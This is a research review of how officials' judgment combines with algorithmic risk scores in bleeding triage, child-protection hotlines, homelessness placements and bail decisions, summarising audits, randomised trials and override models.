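An agency can test whether its officials have information that is missing from the records, even if it doesn't know what that information is. *Auditing for Human Expertise* proposes pairing cases with identical records, swapping the two decisions in some of the pairs, and counting the errors again. If the officials know nothing beyond the record, swapping should remove errors about as often as it adds them. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the officials must have used information outside the record to tell the cases apart.

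Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel who came to emergency departments at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard tool, rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine items, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can go home.

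By a simple comparison, the doctors did no better than the score. They admitted 86 percent of the patients, although only about 42 percent had a bad outcome, defined as needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have caught 98 percent of the patients with bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99 percent, while admitting fewer of the patients without them.

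However, swapping the doctors' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine items added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. It made no difference in the rest, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. So when doctors admitted only one patient in a pair, and only one had a bad outcome, it was nearly always the same patient. Doctors may have asked about blood-thinning drugs, for example, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

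This is strong evidence of private information, but admission itself could have created some of the match between decisions and outcomes, because urgent treatment counted as a bad outcome and admitted patients were in a better position to receive it. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and that the data included patients who went home and later returned. The same problem would be far worse at a child-protection hotline, where foster-care placement seldom follows a report that the team screened out. A team that chose cases at random would therefore still appear to predict placement.

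### Cases the model cannot tell apart

Identical records quickly become scarce as the number of features grows. Even with nine items, the bleeding patients had hundreds of different combinations, and most combinations included only a few patients. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, get around this by grouping cases that a model can't tell apart, even if their records differ. An analyst first chooses the set of models that the agency could realistically use. A group *S* qualifies if, for every model *f* in that set,

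$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha$$

where α is a small number. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, so within such a group, none of the models' predictions has more than a slight relationship with what happens. The analyst then checks whether the official's judgments do.

The 1,000 hotline reports are such a group, because every model must give identical records the same prediction. Let *J* be 1 when an official correctly recognises that the former partner has returned, and 0 otherwise. The covariance of *J* with harm is 0.06 − 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.045. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that, compared with any of the models, using the official's judgment within a group lowers the average squared error by at least four times the square of this covariance, apart from a small allowance for α. The guaranteed reduction here is about 0.008, and the actual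 reduction is about 0.016, from 0.090 to 0.074.

The researchers tested the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition and three radiologists. The radiologists were no more accurate overall than the models at diagnosing a partly or fully collapsed lung. But the method identified 148 patients (29.6 percent) for whom all eight models had diagnosed a collapse. In this group, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 percent of the patients who had no collapse, but missed between 7 and 27 percent of the real cases. Whether a hospital should prefer their judgment therefore depends on how serious it considers each kind of error.

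The radiologists had seen only the same X-rays as the models, so their advantage came from reading the images differently, and a better model might remove it. The test can show that people add something to a given set of models, but not whether the cause is missing data or weak models. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so what looked like expertise could have been habits shared across the profession.

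Even when a test succeeds, the improvement may be small. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the bleeding patients and divided them into seven groups that simple models could not break down further. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference within the margin of error.

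Using the doctors selectively looked more promising. One rule left decisions to doctors only for the group of patients where their judgment added most, and automated the other 86 percent of decisions. It would have admitted 54 percent of the patients who had no bad outcome, while the doctors admitted 77 percent. But it would have caught only 97.4 percent of the patients who did have a bad outcome, and guidelines recommend at least 99 percent.

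Schechtman and colleagues apply a similar test to university advisers. They regard passing it as necessary but not sufficient for expertise, because something other than the advisers' knowledge may link their decisions to the outcomes. Suppose weekend calls to a hotline are more serious than weekday calls, the record doesn't include the day, and the weekend supervisor is quicker to investigate. Decisions to investigate would then predict harm among calls with identical records, even if the supervisor knew nothing about the families. Schechtman and colleagues therefore recommend looking for other evidence, such as accounts of how advisers actually decide. They add that the test doesn't establish whether the official's action made a good outcome more likely.

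### Errors that officials and algorithms share

Officials also need some idea of how good the algorithm is, but they often have little. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person in this position can be certain of benefiting from an AI system's predictions. If the person knew exactly how the predictions relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. Without that knowledge, the answer depends on whether the person and the system make the same mistakes.

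If their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, and the person can at least assume that the predictions have some minimum relationship with the truth, there is a cautious way to use them that always helps. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a gain is guaranteed only when

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{variance of the person's errors}}{\text{variance of the person's judgments}}$$

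Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the system's, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the system's predictions and the truth. For instance, if half the variation in a person's judgments is error, relying on the system is safe only if γ is less than half of δ. The more errors the two share, the better the system or the worse the person must be for this to be safe.

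Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on a benchmark of questions about future events, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and 0.22 on predictions about the results of 43 social-science experiments. Telling the model to reason against the obvious answer lowered the correlation to 0.50 for future events and −0.34 for the experiments. No other prompt made either correlation negative. Some of the correlation on future events may be unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

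These figures don't apply directly to risk scores, but the mechanism could easily operate at a hotline, where the team and the score may agree and both be wrong. If a hostile relative has filled a family's file with false reports, the score will be too high, and a team that reads the file will probably be too worried. The Colorado and Allegheny models also learned from earlier officials' decisions to remove children, so they may repeat mistakes that officials still make.

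### When overrides are scarce

Even a justified override can be a poor use of resources, because an agency that sends its last free investigator to one family can't send that person to another the next day. Pokharel and colleagues work out when a caseworker with a limited number of overrides should use one. In their model, two households need the same housing place in each of a fixed number of periods. The default gives the place to the household in greater need, but the caseworker can override it if the other household would benefit more. The gain from an override is the difference in benefit, or zero if the needier household would also benefit more.

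The simplest case has two periods and one override. If the caseworker saves the override, they will use it in the second period whenever there is any gain at all, because there is nothing left to save it for. A saved override is therefore worth the expected gain in one period, $E[\Delta]$, where Δ is the gain. The caseworker should use it in the first period only if

$$\Delta_1 \ge E[\Delta]$$

Suppose the gain is zero half the time and otherwise follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that small gains are common and large ones increasingly rare. The expected gain is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, or 0.5, and the caseworker should override in the first period if the gain is at least 0.5. The probability of this is

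$$P(\Delta_1 \ge 0.5) = \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-0.5} \approx 0.30$$

This rule yields an average gain of about 0.80 over the two periods. A caseworker who overrode at the first opportunity, however small the gain, would average 0.75, and one who could see both gains in advance would average 0.875.

With more time left, the caseworker should be choosier. With three periods and still one override, saving it is worth 0.80, so the threshold in the first period rises to 0.80 and the chance of using the override in that period falls to about 22 percent. In general, the caseworker should override when the immediate gain exceeds what one more override would add to the remaining periods.

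Doubling every gain doesn't change how often the caseworker should override. The mean of the positive gains becomes 2 and the threshold becomes 1, so the probability is still ½*e*^(−0.5). Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides, across a broad family of distributions. The override rate does depend on the shape of the distribution. If most gains are small but a few are very large, the caseworker should wait for a very large one. In the most extreme distribution they simulated, a caseworker following the best policy used the single override in the first of two periods less than 1 percent of the time. When households' benefits varied little around their average, the rate was about 35 percent.

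An agency could therefore misread a low override rate. Officials who rarely depart from a score may be deferring to it, or they may be sensibly waiting for a case where an override would prevent a disaster. In the model, however, the caseworker knows exactly how large the gain from each override would be. An official who can't tell a large gain from a small one will save overrides for the wrong cases.

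### Homelessness placements in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there chose between shelters and transitional housing by their own judgment, without a scoring formula, so the researchers had to construct a default that could be overridden. They fitted a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to 34 features of the households. They treated its predictions as the usual practice and counted any placement that differed as an override.

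Overrides varied with the space available. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter instead were 4.8 percent lower for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week, and 2.6 percent higher for each additional household that had left a shelter. Overrides from shelter to transitional housing were less common after shelter places opened up. They were slightly more common after transitional places opened up, but that result was not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

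The odds of an override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. In the model, caseworkers use their overrides early when they don't expect a much better opportunity later.

Pokharel and colleagues caution that these results are descriptive. Staffing and intake schedules could produce the same calendar pattern, for example if households that wait over the weekend are in worse shape by Monday and need unusual placements. The link with available space fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people use discretion more freely when resources are less scarce. The researchers could not observe how much any household gained from an override, so they could not tell whether caseworkers chose the right households.

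## Evidence from child-protection screening

Child protection offers better evidence on officials' judgment than the St. Louis records do. In one county, staff saw wrong scores because of a software fault. In several other counties, only some of the officials deciding similar reports saw a score.

### When the displayed score was wrong

After Allegheny County introduced its tool, it discovered that the software had been giving the model wrong inputs. Real-time database queries sometimes returned zeros instead of the true values, including those for a family's past contact with the agency. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova described the fault in 2020 and again in a longer 2022 paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They calculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the score the worker saw.

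The data covered 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the tool and 10,946 from the 17 months after. They excluded reports that the law requires the county to investigate, because staff had no choice about those.

Staff responded to the tool. The first version already flagged reports with a placement score of 18 or more, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen one out. The share of reports that staff investigated rose from 65 to 77 percent among those whose correct score was 18 or more, and fell from 61 to 49 percent among the rest.

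But staff did not simply follow wrong scores. When the displayed score was too low, the odds that they investigated were 70 percent higher than for other reports with the same correct score, after allowing for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. These investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. The odds that the county later provided services or reopened an earlier case were 2.8 times as high as for comparable reports with accurate scores.

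When the displayed score was too high, the odds of an investigation rose by only about 19 percent, and the families were no less likely to receive services afterwards. Mistaken flags may have influenced staff more. Staff investigated flagged reports more often even when the flag was an error, and those investigations led to services less often. This could be automation bias, but only 41 reports carried a mistaken flag, too few to be confident that it was.

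The study's main weakness is that the fault did not affect scores at random. A false zero changes a score only if the true figure was not zero, so the scores that were too low probably belonged to families with a record. Staff may have investigated these families because they were riskier in ways that even the correct score missed, and might have done so whatever score they saw. Some scores also differed because information about the adults in a case changed after the call, for instance when a different person was named as the perpetrator. An investigation can produce such changes, so a few reports may appear to have been scored too low because staff investigated them. The researchers expected these changes to have little effect on the scores.

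Staff could still read the correct records in the county's databases, so a working query would have given the model at least some of the information they used to correct the score. The episode is good evidence for keeping someone who can check the files behind a score, but weaker evidence that officials can supply facts no database holds. Many of the staff had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired after it arrived would have done as well.

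The order of work may also have helped, because caseworkers wrote down their own view before seeing the score and could then compare the two. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how an Allegheny caseworker gathered the information, assessed the risk and recommended a decision before running the tool. The supervisor then saw both the recommendation and the score.

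### How much a score changes decisions

In Douglas County, Colorado, child-protection teams seldom changed their decisions because of a screening tool's score. Eiermann and colleagues studied recordings of team meetings made soon after the county introduced the tool, when it was randomly assigning some teams to see the score. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports. Teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they explained the difference away by saying that the tool put too much weight on history and on particular risk factors and lacked context. The researchers found only two decisions that a team changed because of a score, both after seeing a high one.

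The figure of two in 207 understates the tool's influence because teams saw scores for only some of the reports. Transcripts also record only what people say aloud, so they would not show that a caseworker silently became more worried after seeing a score of 19. The researchers found no opposition in principle to the tool, and teams used it where they thought it was informative.

Ignoring a middling score is often reasonable, since it indicates a fairly ordinary level of risk and gives the team little reason to reconsider. Discounting a score because it disagrees with the team is harder to defend. A score could add the most when it disagrees, and a team that always explains the disagreement away will never find out whether its explanation is right. However, the teams' complaints about history and context accurately described the tool, which does not receive the new allegation.

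Haim and Vaithianathan had a far larger sample, about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each pairing one person with one report. In the county they studied, some teams met in the morning and others in the afternoon, and a technical limit in the case-management system meant that only the morning teams could see the score. The researchers compared how decisions changed in the two sessions once the tool arrived:

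$$\text{effect} = (M_{\text{after}} - M_{\text{before}}) - (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}})$$

Here *M* and *A* are the shares of reports that morning and afternoon teams screened in. Suppose the morning share fell from 50 to 46 percent and the afternoon share from 50 to 49 percent. The one-point fall in the afternoon presumably reflects something that affected the whole agency, so the estimated effect of the tool is the remaining three-point fall in the morning. This estimate is valid only if the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the tool. It could also understate the effect if people who had used the score in the morning applied what they learned from it in afternoon meetings.

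The effects were small. Morning teams screened in fewer low-scoring reports, and when they opened an investigation, they more often chose the less intrusive of the county's two tracks. Decisions about higher-scoring reports did not change. The effects faded after the first months. The model may have become less accurate, but Haim and Vaithianathan also suggest that workers' discretion and the agency's routines limited its influence.

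If so, the tool mostly reassured people about families with little history. That could spare some families a needless investigation, but many people imagine that such a tool has a quite different purpose, to find endangered children whom everyone missed.

### Whether children came to less harm

To find out whether children benefit, researchers need an outcome that the agency does not control. Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across Colorado. They randomised whether teams could see the family's scores for 4,681 children, who appeared in 2,832 reports over 17 months. A family normally kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

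In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose scores were available to teams had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time (*p* = 0.068). An index that combined injuries with five other kinds of visit, including avoidable emergencies and exposure to drugs, was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). That difference is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The share of children with extreme values on the index fell from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance.

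In January 2025, Grimon and Mills reported a 29 percent fall in injury visits. They had randomised the same 4,681 children, but this result covered only the 3,431 who were reported to child protection in the first year of the trial. They had good reasons to restrict the sample. Those children had at least eight months of hospital records, and the county let teams see everyone's scores when the trial ended, which made the comparison less clear for children reported later. But the researchers had not registered the restriction beforehand, and the later version uses the full sample. The direction of the result is the same, but the result for injuries alone is weaker and no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

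The trial is moderately strong evidence of a benefit, from one mostly white and fairly prosperous county. For 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, the team tried to look up the score and could not. These children fared about the same as those in the comparison group, as one would expect if seeing the score made the difference. But the researchers dropped 238 children because a programming error overwrote some assignments in the early months, and another 80 switched groups during the trial. Under the assumption least favourable to the tool about those 80, the effect on the index shrinks to 0.041 and *p* rises to 0.10.

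Surprisingly, teams with the score did not investigate more high-scoring children than teams without it. Both groups screened in about 30 percent of reports, and in both the chance of an investigation barely rose with the score. Grimon and Mills offer two explanations. First, by law, the decision often depends on the new allegation, regardless of the family's history. Second, the agency already knows many of the high-scoring children, so another visit might add little. In the previous year, it had investigated 30 percent of those with the highest score.

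The tool changed which children the teams chose at a given score. Because assignment was random, the two groups of children faced the same dangers on average. Among the children whom teams screened out, those in the tool group later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower. The agency did little or nothing for most of these families, so the most likely reason is that teams with the tool screened out safer children. This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.033, but other results support it. Investigators found an injury on about 11 percent of the children referred to them by teams with the tool, compared with 6 percent of those referred by teams without it. Among children with high scores, teams with the tool also tended to pick those who had recently been in hospital for injuries and similar problems, even though nobody on the team could see medical records.

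Notes from the meetings suggest how this happened. With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". Nearly all the benefit came from difficult reports, the half whose notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear". The tool lowered the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations in those reports and made no difference in the rest.

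Grimon and Mills think the score saved officials from having to piece together a family's history, so they could consider the allegation in light of it. Discretion is usually justified by the information that officials have and the model lacks. The officials did have such information, but if this explanation is right, they used it better once the model had summarised everything else. The evidence for this mechanism is only suggestive. The difference in vocabulary was small, at a few points, and the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any score, high or low, simply reminded teams to consider the family's past.

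A second randomised study found that officials did act on high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Some supervisors' case records included a risk score. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment.

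The drop in later reports is encouraging but ambiguous. Children in foster care no longer live with the parents who might have been reported, so some of the drop could follow directly from the extra placements. The drop also doesn't show whether those children were better off, because removal can itself harm a child.

### What the algorithm would have done alone

In the Colorado trial, teams did better with the score than without it. The trial did not test whether the teams were needed, because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened in such a group.

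The researchers ranked the children whose scores the teams never saw by score and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30 percent for investigation, the same share that teams investigated. Each child then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the team investigated and whether the algorithm would have selected the child.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
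|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the harm that occurred | Assume the child would have fared no worse without the visit |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit *R* from the harm that occurred | Use the harm that occurred |

When the team and the algorithm agree, the records already contain the answer. The other two cells need assumptions. The first, that nobody loses from a visit that the algorithm cancels, is generous to the algorithm, since some of those visits presumably protected a child. In the remaining cell, a child's estimated harm is

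$$\max(y_i - R,\ \underline{H})$$

where $y_i$ is the harm that the child actually suffered, *R* is how much an investigation is supposed to help and $\underline{H}$ is the lowest possible value of the index, which means no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows *R*, so the researchers tried a range of values.

Under these assumptions, the algorithm can never do worse than the teams that lacked the score, because one cell improves and none gets worse, so only the comparison with teams that had the score is informative. With those teams, children did better than under the algorithm-only rule for any *R* below 1 standard deviation and about as well for larger values, but the difference was never statistically significant. An *R* of 1 standard deviation would be a very large benefit, about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and those who did not.

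A rough calculation shows that the result depends heavily on the lower limit $\underline{H}$. If teams' choices were unrelated to the score, which is nearly true here, about 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 percent, of children would be in the cell where children benefit. Without the lower limit, an *R* of only 0.24 would reduce average harm by 0.21 × 0.24, or 0.05, and the algorithm would match the teams with the tool. With the limit, *R* must be much larger, because more than half of the children had no hospital visits after the report and an investigation cannot reduce visits below zero. The conclusion therefore depends on hospital visits being a good measure of harm. If many of those children suffered harm that never led to a hospital visit, the estimate omits any benefit the algorithm would have had for them.

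The method also assumes that every investigation helps by the same amount, up to that limit. The estimate makes the algorithm look better than it is if high scorers gain less than others because the agency has recently visited them, and worse than it is if they gain more.

The score is also a weak comparison because it doesn't include the new allegation. The result is a good reason not to let this score make the decision, but a tool with more information might do better. Grimon and Mills also tested an extreme case, a rule with perfect foresight that investigated the 30 percent of children who went on to suffer most. That rule did better than the teams using the tool only if an investigation lowered the index by more than about 0.5 standard deviations.

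They also asked whether a milder rule, such as Allegheny's default of investigating the highest scores, would have helped. It might have for teams without the tool. Children with a score of 20 whom those teams screened out went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.1 for those screened out by teams that could see the score (*p* = 0.070 for the difference). Teams with the tool still screened out many children with a 20 but chose them better, so requiring them to investigate every child with that score would have added many visits for little gain.

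### Racial gaps in investigations

Black families are more likely than other families to face an investigation, and critics worry that a model trained on past decisions will perpetuate this disparity. The decisions officials make with the score can be compared with what the score alone would have decided and with what officials decided before they had it.

On the first comparison, the Allegheny studies agree that the racial gap was smaller under staff decisions than it would have been under the algorithm alone. Cheng and colleagues used the county's data from August 2016 to July 2018 and estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The actual gap was 9 points. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* gives gaps of 15 points for the algorithm and 9 for staff. It counts reports rather than children and compares those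 involving at least one Black child with all others, which may explain part of the difference between the studies' figures.

Cheng and colleagues observed staff at work and interviewed them. They found that staff considered all the information they had about a report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. In aggregate, this narrowed the gap. The algorithm predicted its target outcomes better than staff did, but the interviews suggested that staff were pursuing a different goal. This fits the distinction between a proxy target and an agency's real aims.

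A narrower gap does not by itself show good judgment. If staff had followed the algorithm in half of all reports and tossed a coin in the rest, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to 10, almost exactly what happened, because a coin toss is equally likely to select any child. Decisions that depart from the score for reasons unrelated to race tend to reduce the effect of a racial gap in the scores. To show that the departures were wise, researchers would need evidence that staff correctly identified the Black children whose risk the score overstated. Cheng and colleagues accept that some difference in investigation rates could be justified if need or risk differs between groups, but nobody observes true risk directly.

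The findings conflict on the second comparison, between the racial gap before the tool and the gap after it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports a gap of 9 points both before and after. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap narrowed somewhat. They also describe a county-commissioned evaluation by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, which found that the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations but may have widened the gap in accuracy. Haim and Vaithianathan report that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also found smaller gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions, case openings and removals from home.

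All four studies concern the same tool in the same county, so their results probably conflict because they measure different quantities. They differ in which reports they include, how they define the groups and how far into the process they follow a family. They also rely largely on comparing the years before and after the tool was introduced, so anything else that changed in the county could affect their results.

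The Colorado trial avoids that problem but includes only 170 Black children. Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With the tool, nearly all of that gap disappeared. This large reduction rests on very small groups, some with as few as 23 children. When Grimon and Mills also used hospital records to identify Black children, the reduction was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. They estimate that following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic children and more children from poor families than teams did. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

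Giving officials a score did not clearly widen racial gaps in any of these counties. The evidence that it narrowed them is suggestive in Colorado and disputed in Allegheny.

### Who built the tools, and which studies overlap

Rhema Vaithianathan of the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand led the development of the Allegheny tool and the one in the Colorado trial, and the centre worked with Douglas County on its tool. Vaithianathan also co-wrote two of the studies, the one based on morning and afternoon sessions and the one with Rittenhouse on racial gaps. Readers may reasonably give more weight to outside evaluations, although small effects that fade are not the results a developer would hope to publish.

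Grimon and Mills did not build the tool they tested, but their trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein led, and the centre did the randomisation. Eiermann and colleagues did not help develop the Douglas County tool. Chouldechova had earlier led an evaluation of the Allegheny tool's fairness.

These papers provide fewer separate tests than their number suggests. The Allegheny studies use overlapping years of records from the same hotline. The Douglas County transcripts come from a larger randomised trial by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman, who also wrote the transcript study with a fourth researcher, so the trial and the transcript study are parts of one project.

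Grimon and Mills probably studied a different county from Haim and Vaithianathan, but this is uncertain because neither paper names its county. Both describe a large county in the western United States with similar teams and a similar tool. The dates suggest two counties, because one trial began in November 2020 and the other county introduced its tool in December 2021. Haim and Vaithianathan also call the Colorado trial's setting "similar" to their own, which would be a strange way to describe the same agency. Their data contain at least three times as many observations a month as the other paper's, though they may count adults as well as children.

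### Why the findings differ

The studies put the score in front of different people at different moments, and then measured different things.

| Study | Who decided, and when | Comparison | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | A caseworker and a supervisor, at the hotline | Before and after the tool; right and wrong scores | Investigations, services |
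| Cheng and colleagues | The same | Staff and the algorithm alone | Investigations by race, interviews |
| Eiermann and colleagues | A team, at the hotline | None; recordings of meetings | What teams said and decided |
| Grimon and Mills | A team, at the hotline | Random assignment of families | Hospital visits, investigations |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | A team, at the hotline | Morning and afternoon sessions | Investigations and their type |
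| Baron and colleagues | A supervisor, in child-protection investigations | Randomised access to the score | Placements, services, later reports |

The stage of the case probably explains why supervisors in Northampton County acted on high scores and the Colorado teams did not. At the hotline, the new allegation often determines the decision. The family's history is more directly relevant later, when someone has to decide how closely to watch the family or what help to offer. But using a score later does not guarantee a benefit. Haim and Vaithianathan cite two studies of scores in investigations. One found that investigations of poorer families increased in some counties of a state while gaps narrowed in others. The other, covering 121 counties, found no clear reduction in later assessments for maltreatment.

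Teams may also make better decisions than one person, because several people are more likely to notice a fact that one would overlook and can remind each other to check the score. There is little direct evidence for this. Grimon and Mills found no statistically clear difference in the benefit to children between larger and smaller teams, and the county did not set team sizes at random. In Allegheny, where only a caseworker and a supervisor made the decision, staff still caught many scores that were too low.

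The choice of outcome can affect what a study concludes about a tool. In the Colorado trial, the tool reduced later reports to the agency by 5 percent. Reports from the police fell by 12.5 percent, and reports from teachers and other education staff rose by about 8 percent. None of these changes was statistically significant. A researcher who had only the agency's own files would have concluded that the tool had no detectable effect on children, whereas Baron and colleagues found a fall on the same kind of measure.

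The same caution applies to studies that count investigations. In Colorado, such a count would have missed the improvement, which came from how workers chose which children to investigate at each score. Neither the Douglas County transcripts nor the study of morning and afternoon sessions could have revealed such a change without hospital records or another outside measure of harm. The small effects on decisions in those two studies are therefore compatible with either a real benefit to children or none.

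## Evidence from courts, hiring, medicine and job centres

Overrides are easier to evaluate at bail hearings than in child-protection screening. A bail judge is usually supposed to consider only whether the defendant will miss a court date or, in many places, commit a new offence, so researchers can count mistakes without first working out what the judge was trying to achieve.

### New York judges and an algorithm they never saw

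Much of the later research builds on *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which used the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict failure to appear in court. Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

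The judges may have misjudged the risk these defendants posed, or knowingly accepted it. To find out, the researchers compared lenient and strict judges who heard similar cases. If strict judges ranked defendants as the algorithm did, the extra people they jailed would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions by jailing the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third of their extra detentions came from that group.

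In a simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, cut failures to appear in court by about 25 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42 percent with no more failures to appear. Outcomes are observed only for released defendants (the selective labels problem), so both figures depend on the assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. The comparison of strict and lenient judges doesn't need that assumption.

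Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether judges had useful information that was missing from the record. They trained a second algorithm to predict, from the record alone, whether judges would release a given defendant. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release copies the judges without using anything they saw outside the record. If that extra information had helped on balance, the judges would have done better than the copy, but the copy did much better. Whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern was therefore mostly noise. A defendant's appearance may be part of it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found that an algorithm given only the mug shot could account for up to half of the predictable variation in jailing decisions.

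These results are averages, so some judges may be good. Rambachan later used New York City data to estimate that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes when predicting risk from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### How to tell whether a judge's overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges who received an algorithm's advice in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear and one for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

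Some judges override a tool only because they want to release more people than its designers did, which is a preference and says nothing about skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20 percent) miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores (15 percent) would have done so, the judge's choices added five percentage points. In general, the effect of judge *j*'s discretion is

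$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate if the algorithm had released the same number, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means that discretion made the decisions less accurate.

The second rate is hard to find because the judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released. But cases reach the judges on a given shift more or less at random, so different judges see similar defendants. For all defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group, so the researchers could estimate the whole group's misconduct rate by extending the line through these points to a release rate of 100 percent. Without random assignment, the records would have been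 consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and they give the same share in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, but the standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be a little under half. On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

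Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9 percent, but would have been an estimated 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. On this estimate, detained defendants were no riskier than those released. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to about 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

The main result changes little when the researchers count only violent offences, or weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed 95 percent of the judges.

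### What the better judges appear to use

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, which Meehl worried could explain the best clinician's results in a study. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, judges who did one percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half did, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

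The researchers then compared a better and a worse group of judges. They couldn't identify the best individuals precisely, so the better group contains everyone whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. As in the New York study, the researchers built a copy of each group from the recorded facts. The better judges did better than their copy and the worse judges did worse than theirs, so private information helped the better group but misled the other.

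The report on each defendant included facts that the algorithm ignored, and better and worse judges used them differently. The worse judges were much less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though such factors did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often and ordered treatment for drug or alcohol problems less often. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford.

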